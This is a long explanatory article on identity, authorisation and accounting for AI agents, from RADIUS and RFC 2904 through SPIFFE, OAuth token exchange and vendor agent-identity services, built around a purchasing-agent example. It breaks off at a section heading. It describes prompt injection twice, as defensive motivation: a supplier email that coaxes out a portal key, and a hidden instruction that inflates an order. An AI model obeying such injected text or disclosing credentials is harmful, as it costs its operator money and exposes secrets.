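# Authentication, authorisation and accounting for AI agents inside an organisation and at its boundary with outside parties

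## The AAA model, intranets and extranets, and what an AI agent is

Authentication, authorisation and accounting (AAA) together form the usual way to control access to a computer network. Authentication verifies who is requesting access, authorisation determines what that party may do, and accounting records what it did. Internet engineers documented much of the model around 2000, when people still dialled in to networks by telephone. Organisations now apply it to programs as well as people.

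AI agents are among the newest of those programs. An AI agent is software that repeatedly uses a language model to choose its next action, then carries out that action by calling other programs, known as tools. One agent may read a company's mail, check its inventory and order goods from another company. The operator of each system needs to know which agent is calling and on whose behalf, and needs a record of what it did.

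In security, a principal is any person, organisation or program that can hold an identity and receive permissions. A principal proves its identity with a credential, such as a password, key or certificate.

### One employee's login

RADIUS was already in wide use when Rigney, Willens and colleagues (2000) set out its rules in *Remote Authentication Dial In User Service (RADIUS)*. Organisations then had modems at many sites. Keeping a separate list of users at each site was a burden, so RADIUS put the names, passwords and permissions into one central database.

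An employee might dial in from home with the user name "nemo" and the password "arctangent", both taken from a worked example by Rigney and colleagues. The call reaches a network access server, a machine at the edge of the company's network that connects to the telephone lines and stands between callers and everything inside. The access server prompts for a name and password, then sends the central RADIUS server an Access-Request message containing nemo's name and password, the access server's own address and the number of the port the call came in on.

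The password does not cross the network in readable form. The access server and the RADIUS server share a secret that they never transmit. For each request the access server generates a 16-byte random number, joins it to the secret and runs the result through MD5, a function that turns any input into a 16-byte digest. It pads the password to 16 bytes and combines it with the digest bit by bit, an operation known as XOR:

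hidden password = padded password XOR MD5(shared secret, random number)

The random number travels in the same message, so the RADIUS server, which holds the secret, can compute the same digest and recover the password. An eavesdropper has the random number but lacks the secret. Rigney and colleagues warned that cryptanalysts had published little on the method and that some engineers doubted its strength.

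The RADIUS server first checks the machine that sent the request. If the two share no secret, the server drops the message without a reply. Otherwise it finds nemo's entry in the database and checks the conditions listed there, which always include a correct password and can also limit nemo to particular access servers or ports. If any condition fails, the server returns an Access-Reject. If all of them hold, it can still require further proof by sending an Access-Challenge. In another example, a user called mopsy receives a number, enters it into a smart card and sends back the card's response. The response doesn't match the one the server expects, so the server rejects the login.

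Nemo, however, gets an Access-Accept, which also contains the instruction to connect nemo to the machine at 192.168.1.3 through Telnet, a remote-terminal program. This one reply confirms that nemo passed the password check, which is authentication, and gives the address nemo may reach, which is authorisation. An administrator could change the authorisation without affecting the authentication by editing one line of the database.

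Accounting starts once the connection is up. Under *RADIUS Accounting* (Rigney, 2000), the access server sends a Start record when service begins and a Stop record when it ends, both with the same session identifier so that log readers can pair them. The Stop record can give the length of the session, the amount of data in each direction and the reason it ended, from a list of 18 that includes the user logging out, a dropped line and an expired idle timer. Rigney recommended that the access server keep resending a record until it gets an acknowledgement, and barred the accounting server from acknowledging a record that it had failed to store. The sender can thus tell when a record has gone missing. Neither record holds anything that nemo typed after connecting. *Network Access Server Requirements Next Generation (NASREQNG) NAS Model* (Beadles, 2000) listed auditing, the later examination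 of such records, as a fourth item after authentication, authorisation and accounting.

### Four parties and a chain of agreements

Nemo's employer owned both the user database and the machine at the other end, but a caller often belongs to one organisation and wants a service from another. *AAA Authorization Framework* (Vollbrecht, Calhoun and colleagues, 2000) describes both cases in general terms. It appeared as RFC 2904, in the series in which Internet engineers publish their specifications, but it was an informational memo and a work in progress, not a standard. It covers authorisation, assumes that authentication has already taken place, and leaves out accounting almost entirely.

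The description has four parties. The user wants access to a service. The user home organisation has an agreement with the user, checks whether the user is allowed to use the service, and may hold information that nobody else has, such as a credit limit. The service provider's AAA server approves requests based on an agreement with the home organisation, without specific knowledge of the individual user. The service equipment, which might be a router or a print server, delivers the service.

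Authorisation in this scheme depends on a chain of agreements, each between two parties. In one example, the user's agreement with the home organisation allows access between 9 and 11 every morning. The home organisation's agreement with the service provider allows requests at any time except between 5 and 10 on Sunday mornings. A request must satisfy both agreements, so on Sundays the user has access only between 10 and 11. Neither the user nor the provider needs to know the terms of the other's agreement with the home organisation.

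The chain works only if each party trusts its neighbour before any request arrives. Two organisations can establish this lasting trust with a shared secret, as in RADIUS, or through a certificate authority, an organisation that vouches for the keys of others. A user and a piece of equipment that have never dealt with each other can then rely on it to form a temporary relationship. Vollbrecht and colleagues compared this to card payments, in which a merchant accepts a stranger's card because the card company knows them both.

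The difference between identity and permission is like the difference between a passport and an entry visa. A passport identifies its owner, is hard to forge and lasts for years. A visa usually comes from a different authority, runs for a shorter time and refers to the passport. Similarly, one digital certificate can certify an identity, and a separate, shorter-lived one can certify a role or a clearance.

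### Who contacts whom first

The four parties can exchange their messages in three orders, which Vollbrecht and colleagues called the agent, pull and push sequences. In the agent sequence, "agent" refers to the AAA server acting as a go-between, not to an AI agent.

In the agent sequence, the user sends a request to the AAA server. The server checks its policy, instructs the equipment to set up the service, waits for confirmation and reports back to the user. For instance, a user who wants a connection of one megabit per second sends the request to a bandwidth broker, which configures the router. The risk is that a third party might obtain the service between its approval and its delivery to the user.

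In the pull sequence, the user contacts the equipment directly, and the equipment queries the AAA server before it provides anything. Nemo's login followed this order, with the access server as the equipment.

In the push sequence, the user first obtains a ticket from the AAA server and then presents it to the equipment. The equipment checks that the ticket is genuine and provides the service, without needing to contact the AAA server directly. Tickets usually expire after a set time, and in some applications one ticket can be used for several requests. Someone who steals a copy of a ticket may be able to use it, so the parties have to keep it confidential. Most of the tokens that AI agents carry today serve the same function as these tickets.

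All three orders also work when the home organisation and the service provider are different organisations, which Vollbrecht and colleagues called roaming. For example, an Internet provider might sell other organisations the use of its dial-in lines. In RADIUS, the access server sends the request to a local RADIUS server, which can read the caller's home organisation from the user name and forward the request to that organisation's server. The answer comes back along the same path, and the local server may change it to fit local policy. Brokers can also sit between the two servers, and each one is another party to trust. Vollbrecht and colleagues mentioned a well-known attack on RADIUS in which an intermediary alters the accounting data, such as the length of a session.

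Two more terms from the same period appear in nearly all later work. A policy decision point decides whether to allow a request, and a policy enforcement point, which is a component in the request's path, carries out the decision. In nemo's case, the RADIUS server was the decision point and the access server was the enforcement point. Separating them allows many enforcement points to share one set of rules.

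### Intranets, extranets and zero trust

Shirey (2007), in *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2*, defined an intranet as a network that an organisation uses for its own internal purposes and closes to outsiders. An extranet carries traffic between the organisation and its business partners. TechTarget's *What is an extranet?* lists suppliers, vendors and customers as typical users, who may exchange large volumes of business data. The extranet boundary is the controlled point where an organisation and these outside parties reach a limited part of each other's systems. Firewalls commonly protect the edges of these networks by blocking or passing traffic according to rules. Shirey considers writing these rules the hard part of running a firewall, because they must let legitimate traffic through in both directions while keeping intruders out.

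Organisations have traditionally treated the two groups of users very differently. Staff who had logged in could reach a broad range of systems. Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020), in *Zero Trust Architecture*, a guideline from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traced this to a focus on defending the perimeter. In the government security programmes they reviewed, policies were mostly fixed and older technology could not evaluate each request separately. Administrators therefore put their controls at a few large choke points, where they got the most protection for the effort, but this left little to stop anyone who had passed them.

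Partners got much less access. An organisation does not own a supplier's computers and cannot impose its internal rules on the people who use them. The supplier also needs only a few things, perhaps one database or one order form. Rose and colleagues described the usual solution as special accounts that give access to only the one database, which become hard to manage as partnerships multiply. *Extranet*, an article in the wiki encyclopedia Citizendium, goes further and recommends that machines on an extranet have no connection to an intranet or the open Internet except through encrypted tunnels. The argument for logging at such a boundary is older. Rigney and colleagues argued that a bank of modems is by its nature a link to the outside world and so requires care over security, authorisation and accounting. The same reasoning applies to a portal for suppliers.

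Zero trust is a family of security designs that reject the first half of this arrangement, the broad access for anyone inside, because an inside address proves very little. An attacker who gets past the perimeter, or who steals one employee's password, can move from system to system with the freedom the organisation meant for staff. The larger the area inside the perimeter, the more damage a single security mistake can do. Rose and colleagues compared the old design to an airport, where everyone who has cleared the security checkpoint is trusted to move around the boarding area.

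Their answer is to move the checkpoints close to each resource and make the trusted areas as small as possible. A request from the company's network has to meet the same security requirements as a request from anywhere else. Access lasts for one session and covers only what the task needs, and approval for one system does not give access to another. The decision can also take past behaviour into account. If an employee in human resources normally opens 20 to 30 staff records a day and then opens more than 100 in one day, the system can raise an alert, even though the employee is allowed to see each record.

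Few organisations work this way throughout. Rose and colleagues expected most to combine zero trust with perimeter defence while modernising, and excluded anonymous public services from their principles. NIST's later guide, *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture*, describes example systems for both staff and partners, built with 24 collaborating organisations. Trusting inside addresses is a particular problem with AI agents, because an agent that runs on a company server has an inside address from the start. It therefore gets an employee's access before anyone has considered what it needs.

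### What an AI agent does

Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, treat an agent as a workload, the engineers' word for a running program. Their text is an Internet-Draft, a working document that its authors, from companies including Amazon Web Services, Okta and OpenAI, may still change. They describe the agent's work as a loop:

1. A person or another program may give the agent a task. An agent can also start by itself.
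2. The agent sends the language model the context, which is all the text the model has to work from: the task, standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the results of earlier steps.
3. The model returns output that selects a tool to use.
4. The agent calls that tool. The tool may itself be another agent.
5. The tool returns a result, which the agent can add to the context before it goes back to step 2.

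The loop ends when the model's output or the agent's programming signals that the task is complete, and the agent may then report to whoever set the task. The model only produces text. The surrounding program makes the calls, so it must prove its identity to each tool and get permission to use that tool. The model's output still determines which calls the program makes, and that output depends on everything in the context, including what the tools have sent back.

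Agents mostly get their permissions through technology that predates them, such as OAuth 2.0. This widely deployed framework lets a program obtain limited access to a service without holding the password of the person it acts for. The program requests this access from an authorisation server, often with that person's explicit approval.

The program receives an access token, a time-limited data object that specifies what its holder may do at a given service. The program presents the token with its requests, and the service checks the token before acting. This follows the push sequence, with the token as the ticket.

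Many access tokens are JSON Web Tokens (JWTs), which are signed sets of named fields. A service can use the signature to check a token without calling the server that issued it. In the tokens that Kasselman and colleagues describe, one field identifies the agent, another identifies the person or system it acts for, and others specify the intended service and the permitted actions.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024, is a common format for connecting agents to tools. A tool server is a service that offers functions in this format and describes each one. The agent places the descriptions in the model's context so the model can select a function by name.

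### The purchasing agent

Suppose a manufacturer runs an agent in its purchasing department. The agent reads email from suppliers, queries the company's internal stock and finance systems, and places orders through a supplier's online portal.

A supplier emails to say that the price of a bearing will rise next month. The agent sends the model this email, along with its standing instructions and its list of tools. The model's output calls for a stock check. The agent queries the stock system, finds that 40 bearings remain and adds the figure to the context. On the next pass, the output calls for a budget check, and on the following pass it calls for an order of 200 bearings at the current price. The agent submits the order to the portal, receives a confirmation number and sends the purchasing manager a short report.

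The parts of this example fit the four parties of RFC 2904 in two different ways, depending on whose system the agent is using.

| Party in RFC 2904 | Checking stock and budget | Placing the order |
|---|---|---|
| User | The purchasing agent | The purchasing agent |
| User home organisation | The manufacturer | The manufacturer |
| Service provider's AAA server | The manufacturer's authorisation server | The supplier's authorisation server |
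| Service equipment | The stock and finance systems | The supplier's ordering portal |

The stock check stays within one organisation, as nemo's login did. The order is a case of roaming and depends on a chain of agreements. The manufacturer might let the agent spend up to 5,000 euros per order, while the supplier gives the manufacturer a total of 20,000 euros of credit. An order for 4,000 euros is within the agent's limit, but it still fails if the manufacturer already owes the supplier 18,000 euros.

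The fit is not perfect. The row for the user has room for one party, but here there are two, the agent and the purchasing manager it buys for. The supplier's email has no row, even though it set off the chain of calls that ended in an order. Its sender did not request access to any system, and the agent received the message as ordinary text to read.

Until recently, an employee would have read that email and placed that order. The main differences are that the agent acts at machine speed and that text it reads can redirect it.

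## Authentication: how an agent gets and proves an identity

The stock system must verify that a request comes from the purchasing agent before it can apply that agent's permissions. Nemo typed a password from memory, but a program has to keep its password in a file, a database or the machine's memory, where another program may copy it. Engineers have therefore moved towards short-lived credentials that a program receives automatically when it starts.

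Kasselman and colleagues build their draft on two efforts of this kind. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is a set of open specifications for naming programs and giving them credentials. WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments) is a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) that is developing the same ideas into Internet standards. The draft adds no new protocol. Under it, each agent has exactly one identifier in the WIMSE format, which may be a SPIFFE identifier. By September 2026 the working group had adopted the draft and replaced it with one in the group's own name.

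### Issuing the identity

A SPIFFE identifier has the form `spiffe://trust-domain/path`. The purchasing agent's might be `spiffe://manufacturer.example/purchasing/agent`. The trust domain, here the manufacturer's, is the set of systems whose identities one authority issues and vouches for. The administrator decides what the path means, and the path can be a random string.

No central registry assigns trust domain names, so two organisations could choose the same one. They could not impersonate each other, because each signs its identities with its own keys, but they also could not connect their systems. To avoid this, SPIFFE recommends basing the name on an Internet domain that the organisation owns.

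The identifier alone does not prove the agent's identity, since any program can send it. The agent also needs a pair of keys. It keeps the private key and signs with it, and anyone can check the signatures with the matching public key. The trust domain's authority issues a certificate, a signed document that contains the agent's identifier, its public key and an expiry date. The agent shows the certificate is its own by signing something with the private key, which it never sends.

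The hard part is deciding which program should get the certificate. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes how SPIRE, one implementation of the specifications, does it. An administrator first registers the purchasing agent, listing its identifier and the properties its process must have, such as a particular user ID and file path. After that, no person is involved:

1. A helper program starts on the machine where the purchasing agent will run. SPIFFE calls this helper the SPIRE Agent, though it has nothing to do with AI.
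2. The helper proves which machine it is on. If the manufacturer rents the machine from Amazon, the helper sends the SPIRE server an identity document that Amazon issued for that machine, and the server asks Amazon whether the document is genuine. On other machines the proof can be a key in a security chip, or a code that works only once.
3. The server gives the helper its own certificate and a list of the programs registered for that machine. The helper gets their certificates in advance and stores them.
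4. The purchasing agent starts and asks the helper for its identity over a connection that exists only inside the machine.
5. The helper asks the operating system which process is calling, and looks up its user ID, file path and other properties.
6. If these match the registration, the helper hands over the certificate.

The agent presents no password or token in step 4. SPIFFE's *Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone* deliberately omits them and relies on the operating system's information about the caller, so developers don't have to put an initial secret in the agent's code, where it might leak.

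Kasselman and colleagues mention checks that go much further than a user ID and a file path: evidence from secure hardware, measurements showing that nobody has altered the software, and records of where the software came from. The results can affect whether the agent gets a credential and how long it lasts. For riskier uses, an organisation may want several independent checks. The draft requires no particular check, so two companies can both follow it and know very different amounts about their agents.

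The system replaces each certificate before it expires, and can repeat the checks each time. This prevents the outages that occur when someone forgets to renew a certificate. It also reduces the need for revocation, the withdrawal of a credential before it expires, because a stolen certificate soon stops working.

A certificate can still become inaccurate during its short life. SPIFFE advises against including facts that may change, such as a role or group membership, because a correction takes full effect only when every certificate with the old information has expired. If the purchasing agent's certificate described it as an approved buyer and that approval were withdrawn, the certificate would still describe it that way until it expired. The identifier and the region where the program runs are safer to include.

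### Proving it on each call

TLS is the protocol that encrypts connections to "https" addresses. Normally only the server presents a certificate, but in mutual TLS both sides do. When the purchasing agent connects to the stock system, each side sends its certificate and signs part of the opening exchange with its private key. The stock system can then attribute every request on that connection to the purchasing agent. Someone who recorded the exchange could not reuse it, because each new connection needs a new signature.

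But the proof covers only one connection, and a request often crosses several. The supplier's portal may sit behind a load balancer, a machine that spreads incoming traffic over many servers. The agent's TLS connection ends at the load balancer, which reads the order and forwards it over a second connection. The portal can verify the load balancer but has no direct proof of who placed the order. Kasselman and colleagues note the same problem with other proxies and some cloud platforms.

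The remedy is to sign the messages as well as authenticate the connection. In one WIMSE method, the agent sends two tokens with each request. The first, an identity token signed by the trust domain's authority, contains the agent's identifier and public key. The agent creates the second, a proof token, for each request and signs it with its private key. The proof token specifies the intended recipient, an expiry time, a unique number and a hash of the identity token (a short digest that would differ for any other token). The portal checks the authority's signature on the identity token, then uses the public key in that token to check the proof token. Proxies can forward both tokens unchanged.

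Another WIMSE method signs parts of the web request, including the HTTP method, the path, a digest of the content and the identity token. If anything along the way changed an order from 200 bearings to 2,000, the signature would no longer match. Developers have to choose the signed parts carefully. Kasselman and colleagues point out that the path field does not include the server's name, so a signature that omits the name might also be valid at another server.

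OAuth has its own version, called DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession). An ordinary OAuth access token is a bearer token, which anyone who holds it can use. With DPoP, the agent creates a key pair and signs its request for an access token. The authorisation server puts a hash of the public key into the token it issues, which makes it a key-bound token. On every later call, the agent sends the token with a new signed proof that contains the request's method and address, the time, a unique number and a hash of the token. The service accepts the call only if the key that signed the proof matches the hash in the token. DPoP does not show which program owns the key, so the agent still has to authenticate to the authorisation server separately. The proof also leaves out the content of the request, so the service cannot use it to detect whether someone has changed the details of a purchase order.

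Unlike mutual TLS authentication, a signed message is not tied to a connection. Someone who captures the complete message may therefore be able to send it again, and the supplier would receive a second order for 200 bearings. The usual defences are to make messages expire quickly and to reject any message whose unique number has already been used.

Tokens without a key are even easier to replay, so SPIFFE recommends certificates over its older token format wherever possible. It accepts, however, that tokens may be the only option when a proxy sits between two programs. The WIMSE identity token would remove the need for this compromise, but SPIFFE's version, specified in *WIT-SVID*, is still "incubating".

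### Shortcuts and what they lose

Many agents use none of these methods. The simplest shortcut is to give an agent a password that people or other programs also use. Every caller then appears to the service as the same user. If the password leaks, the company has to change it everywhere at once, which makes it tempting to delay the change.

A static API key is a long random string that a service issues to a customer and accepts until it expires or someone cancels it. Kasselman and colleagues advise against using one as an agent's identity. It is a bearer credential with no link to a private key, it doesn't identify the program that presents it, it usually lasts a long time, and replacing it takes work. It is convenient, though, because a developer can paste it into a settings file and have a working agent in a minute. *IETF AIMS*, a post on the IAMDevBox blog, cites an analysis of more than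 5,200 open-source MCP servers in which 53% relied on static keys and 8.5% used OAuth. These figures are second-hand and describe published code, which may differ from what companies run.

Agents also share keys for an organisational reason. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), an exploratory draft that does not represent the position of Carleton's employer, Anthropic, considers platforms where staff create a new agent for each chat channel or code repository. The employee who creates the agent usually has no authority to issue credentials for the systems it will use. Nobody wants to file a request for each agent, so they all end up with the same credential, and those systems can no longer distinguish one agent's actions from another's.

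An agent running under an employee's local account can be hard to distinguish from the employee. A coding agent that a developer starts on a laptop usually has the developer's user ID and, unless something restricts it, can read the same files, saved passwords and login sessions. If the agent sends a request through one of those sessions, the service records the developer's name. Checks like SPIRE's also help less here, because the agent shares its user ID with everything else the developer runs. Disabling the account to stop the agent would also lock out the developer.

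### A stolen credential

Suppose the purchasing agent accidentally writes its credential for the supplier's portal into an error log, and a thief copies the credential on the day it was issued. If nobody notices, the type of credential determines how long the thief can use it.

| Credential in the log | What else the thief needs | Longest possible use |
|---|---|---|
| Shared password | Nothing | Until someone changes it |
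| API key valid for 90 days | Nothing | 2,160 hours |
| Bearer token valid for one hour | Nothing | 1 hour |
| Key-bound token valid for one hour | The private key | None without the key |

Cutting the token's lifetime from 90 days to one hour leaves a thief 2,160 times less time to use it, but the loss may not fall nearly as much. A program can send an order in under a second, so an hour is enough to use up the manufacturer's 20,000 euros of credit. A thief who can keep reading the log will also find a new token there every hour. Binding the token to a key protects better in both cases, as long as the key is not in the log too.

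Key-binding does not help if the thief controls the machine the agent runs on, because the thief can sign with the key stored there. A security chip can make the key very hard to copy, so that the thief has to stay on the machine to use it, but the chip cannot distinguish the thief's requests from the agent's. Kasselman and colleagues recommend such hardware where it is available but do not require it. Some new designs do not yet bind credentials to keys. In Carleton's scheme, the signed statement that an agent exchanges for an access token is still a bearer credential, and the draft lists proof of possession among its unfinished parts.

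### Keeping credentials from the model

A credential can also leak through the agent's own model. Kasselman and colleagues state that the model must not have access to the agent's credentials or to those for its tools. Anything in the model's context can reappear in its output, which may go into an email, a report or a call to an outside tool. The context itself often goes to another company's servers, where the model runs.

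An attacker can steal a key from a model's context through prompt injection, which is text that the model reads as data but follows as an instruction. For example, a supplier's email might ask for the portal key "to verify the account", and the model may include the key in its reply. Keeping the key out of the context prevents the model from disclosing it.

The model doesn't need the key. To order bearings, it outputs a function name, a part number and a quantity. The program running the model can add the key when it sends the request, and remove the key from anything that goes back into the context.

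That is enough for an agent with a few fixed functions, but not for one that can run commands or read files. Such an agent could open the settings file that holds the key, and the key would then reach the model in a tool result. It is safer to keep the credential in a separate component, often a proxy, that is isolated from the agent's program. The agent proves its own identity to the proxy and sends the order without the supplier's key, and the proxy adds the key and makes the call. An attacker who redirects the agent may still get a bad order placed through the proxy, but cannot steal the key and use it elsewhere.

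### Two commercial services

Microsoft and Amazon both sell identity services for agents, and they divide the work differently.

In Microsoft Entra Agent ID, an organisation first creates an agent identity blueprint, a template for agents of one kind, and then uses it to create an identity for each agent. The blueprint holds the credentials, and the individual identities cannot have any, according to Microsoft's *Agent Identities, Blueprints, and Users* (2026). An agent that works without a user therefore needs the two exchanges described in Microsoft's *Agent autonomous app OAuth flow* to get an access token. First the blueprint authenticates to Entra, Microsoft's identity service, specifies which agent identity it is acting for and receives an intermediate token. The agent identity then presents this token in place of a credential and requests access to, for example, the finance system.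 Entra checks that the token belongs to that agent's blueprint before it issues the access token.

The blueprint can authenticate with a certificate or with a managed identity, a credential that Microsoft's cloud issues and renews automatically. Microsoft also allows a static secret, but only for development. A company with 500 purchasing agents would have a single blueprint to protect, and each agent would still appear under its own identity in the systems it used. But anyone who stole the blueprint's credential could request tokens for all 500. Microsoft also documents a sidecar, a separate program that runs beside the agent and handles its authentication, so that the agent's code doesn't have to handle tokens.

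Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Identity, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), uses an encrypted vault to store the API keys and tokens that other companies issue. AWS's *Features of AgentCore Identity* explains that the vault releases them only to an agent that proves its workload identity. AWS creates this identity automatically when a company deploys an agent on its hosting service, and AWS's *Understanding workload identities* also explains how to create one by hand for an agent that runs elsewhere.

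AWS's *Securing AI agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Identity* describes an agent that needs three tokens to book meetings in a user's Google calendar. The user gets the first by logging in to a web application. The agent exchanges it for its own token, tied to that user, and uses this second token to retrieve a third from a vault. Google issued the third token after the user gave consent. The vault stores it under the agent and the user together, so the agent cannot retrieve it while working for somebody else.

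AWS lets a company identify a user by sending a plain user name instead of a signed token, but this is less secure. AWS's *Authenticate and authorize with Inbound Auth and Outbound Auth* warns that the service does not verify the name and relies on the calling program to supply the right one. It recommends signed tokens for production systems whose operators have an identity provider.

The vault protects a token in storage, but the agent's code still receives the token when it needs to make a call. AWS's sample code for reading from Google Drive includes a line that prints the token on the screen. The model receives the token only if the developer also passes that output to the model, which is easy to do by accident.

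AgentCore Gateway, a related product, can remove the token from the agent's code. According to AWS's *Set up outbound authorization for your gateway*, it sits between the agent and its tools and authenticates to each tool itself, with an API key, an OAuth credential or an Amazon role. The manufacturer could store the supplier's key there, and the purchasing agent would never hold it. This protection depends on the settings, since AWS now lists token passthrough as an option for agents hosted on its own platform.

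### What the identity attaches to

An agent can keep the same identity overnight while changing far more than an employee does in a training course. For example, the manufacturer might replace the model, rewrite the standing instructions and add a tool that makes payments.

None of these systems ties the identity to the model or its instructions by default. SPIRE checks properties such as the user ID and file path, which don't change when someone edits instructions stored in a database. AWS's *AgentCore Identity terminology* defines a workload identity as representing a logical application, independent of particular hardware. In Carleton's scheme, an agent's identifier is permanent, even if the agent is renamed, and is never reassigned to another agent.

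The manufacturer could instead derive the identifier from a hash of the model's name, the instructions and the list of tools, so that changing any of them produced a new identity. The supplier would then know which configuration it had approved, but it would have to approve a new one after every edit, even a spelling correction in the instructions. The hash would still miss some changes, because a company that hosts a model can update it without changing its name.

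Combining a stable identifier with a configuration check seems more practical. Kasselman and colleagues list configuration among the things a system can check before issuing or renewing a credential. The manufacturer could approve a set of instructions and tools, record its hash and refuse to renew the certificate of an agent that no longer matches. The agent would keep its name and history, but after an unapproved change it would lose access when its current certificate expired.

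An organisation also has to decide how long an identity should last. A new identity for each task would make it easy to separate jobs in the records, and a credential stolen during one task would be useless in the next. Registering that many identities by hand would be impractical. In Carleton's draft, the service avoids this by approving the issuing platform once and then accepting agents it has never seen before. The agents in that draft may last for weeks or months rather than a single task, though, and someone investigating an old order needs an identifier that still refers to the same agent.

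A lasting identifier with short-lived credentials and a separate reference number for each task would serve both purposes for the purchasing agent. Retiring the agent is then fairly simple, because the platform stops issuing credentials for it. In an example from Carleton, the signed statement that an agent exchanges for an access token is valid for five minutes. If the access token then lasts an hour, a retired agent could keep its access for up to 65 minutes. The draft does not yet include a way to tell other services that the agent has been permanently retired. Somebody also has to take over any documents the agent owned.

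Even an identity that covered the model, the instructions and every tool would leave out the emails the agent reads. Suppose a supplier's message contains a hidden instruction to order 2,000 bearings instead of 200, and the model follows it. The purchasing agent signs the order with its own key, under a valid certificate, from the right machine. The portal checks the signature and correctly finds that the order came from the manufacturer's purchasing agent and that nobody altered it on the way. But the signature check can't detect that the purchasing manager never wanted 2,000 bearings.

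## Delegation: on whose authority the agent acts

The supplier's portal can verify that the purchasing agent placed an order, but not whether the agent had anyone's authority to place it. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693) distinguishes two ways a program can act for a user. In impersonation, the program receives the user's rights within a limited context, and the service cannot distinguish it from the user. In delegation, the program keeps its own identity, and the service can identify it as acting for the user.

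If the purchasing agent impersonates the purchasing manager, the finance system's records show only that the manager looked up the budget. Under delegation, they show that the agent looked it up for the manager. An agent can also act with no user present, for example by reordering bearings at 3 a.m. because the stock has fallen below 50. Nobody asked for that order, so the agent uses permissions that an administrator gave it directly.

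Kasselman and colleagues match these cases to existing OAuth procedures. When a manager delegates, they log in through a browser and approve the access the agent has requested. The authorisation server then sends the agent a code, which the agent exchanges for an access token, authenticating with its own credential. For the 3 a.m. order, the agent authenticates as itself and requests a token without anyone's approval.

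*Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) would not permit the 3 a.m. order in that form, because it requires every agent to work under a delegation from a user. The manager could meet this requirement by giving the agent a standing delegation to reorder bearings for the next three months. Every order would then have a responsible person, but the orders would stop if the manager left and the company closed their account.

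### Exchanging one token for another

Suppose the manager starts a job in the company's purchasing application, which passes the manager's token to the agent. The finance system does not accept that token, because the authorisation server issued it for the purchasing application. Under RFC 8693, the agent can exchange it:

1. The agent authenticates to the authorisation server and sends two tokens. The subject token identifies the manager, and the actor token identifies the agent. The request also specifies the finance system as the target and asks for permission to read budgets.
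2. The server validates both tokens and applies its own policy. The manager's token may contain a `may_act` field that identifies who can act for the manager, and the server can check the agent against it.
3. The server returns a new token for the finance system.

The new token might contain these fields:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://auth.manufacturer.example",
  "aud": "https://finance.manufacturer.example",
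  "exp": 1796475600,
  "scope": "budget.read",
  "sub": "manager@manufacturer.example",
  "act": {
    "sub": "spiffe://manufacturer.example/purchasing/agent"
  }
}
```

The first three fields give the issuer, the intended service and the expiry time, and `scope` lists the permissions. The `sub` (subject) field identifies the user, and `act` (actor) identifies the agent. If the agent sends only the manager's token, the server cannot express delegation, and any token it issues will have no `act` field and will identify only the manager to the finance system. The server should also require the agent to authenticate. Otherwise, anyone who stole the manager's token could exchange it for tokens to other systems.

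The purchasing agent might pass part of the job to a second agent, which compares suppliers' quotes and needs to know the budget. This quote agent makes an exchange of its own, and the server can record both agents by nesting one `act` field inside another:

```json
"act": {
  "sub": "spiffe://manufacturer.example/quotes/agent",
  "act": {
    "sub": "spiffe://manufacturer.example/purchasing/agent"
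  }
}
```

The outer entry is the current actor. RFC 8693 requires the finance system to base its decision only on the token's top-level fields and this current actor. Earlier actors are "informational only". The finance system therefore cannot refuse the request because the purchasing agent, an earlier actor, has a lower spending limit, or because an administrator suspended it a minute ago. The authorisation server must put any limit on the purchasing agent in the token's scope during the exchange.

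But the standard does not require the server to narrow the authority a token carries. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, points out that recording a chain of delegation does not reduce the authority passed along it. A token could list five agents correctly and still give the fifth all the authority that the manager gave the first.

Two Internet-Drafts describe further gaps. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) notes that the standard has no common rules for extending a chain over several exchanges or validating it afterwards. It proposes six formats, which differ in how much of the chain they disclose. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) adds that existing specifications have no consistent way to represent the actor across different kinds of token. Two vendors can therefore both support delegation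 and still misread each other's tokens. Tokens for another organisation's systems also raise questions of trust between the two organisations' authorisation servers.

### Permissions along the chain

The usual rule for narrowing authority is an intersection:

effective permissions = what the delegator holds ∩ what the agent may hold ∩ what the delegator passes on

When the first agent delegates to the second, the first agent's effective permissions become the first term. The table applies the rule to both agents.

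| | Purchasing agent | Quote agent |
|---|---|---|
| Delegator holds | `stock.read`, `budget.read`, `order.create`, `contract.sign` | `stock.read`, `budget.read`, `order.create` |
| Agent may hold | `stock.read`, `budget.read`, `order.create`, `supplier.edit` | `stock.read`, `budget.read`, `catalogue.search` |
| Delegator passes on | `stock.read`, `budget.read`, `order.create` | `budget.read`, `order.create` |
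| Effective permissions | `stock.read`, `budget.read`, `order.create` | `budget.read` |

The agent can't sign contracts, even though the manager can. The agent could edit supplier records for somebody with that right, but the manager doesn't have it. In the second column, the purchasing agent carelessly passes on `order.create`, but the quote agent still can't place orders because the company never allows it to.

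The quote agent also loses `catalogue.search`, which it may need. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) recommends that an agent in this position get a new grant from someone who holds the permission, rather than treat the permission as part of the original delegation.

Muruaga defines the same operation for four components of authority. Permitted resources, actions and classes of data shrink by intersection. Prohibited combinations of actions accumulate by union, so an agent further down the chain cannot remove a prohibition. A component outside the agents does the calculation.

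Money and time need their own rules. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* requires that a delegation not outlast the one it came from, and that the budgets of agents working in parallel not add up to more than the parent has left. If the purchasing agent has 5,000 euros, it can't give two agents 3,000 each, even though each amount is below 5,000. Comparing permissions requires knowing what they mean. A program can check whether `budget.read` appears in two lists, but someone has to define reading one customer's case as narrower than reading all support records.

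An agent may also be a poor judge of who should receive its permissions. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) suggests "meta-permissions", which limit what an agent may grant to others, and an external verifier for agents that cannot assess whether another agent is trustworthy.

### The confused deputy

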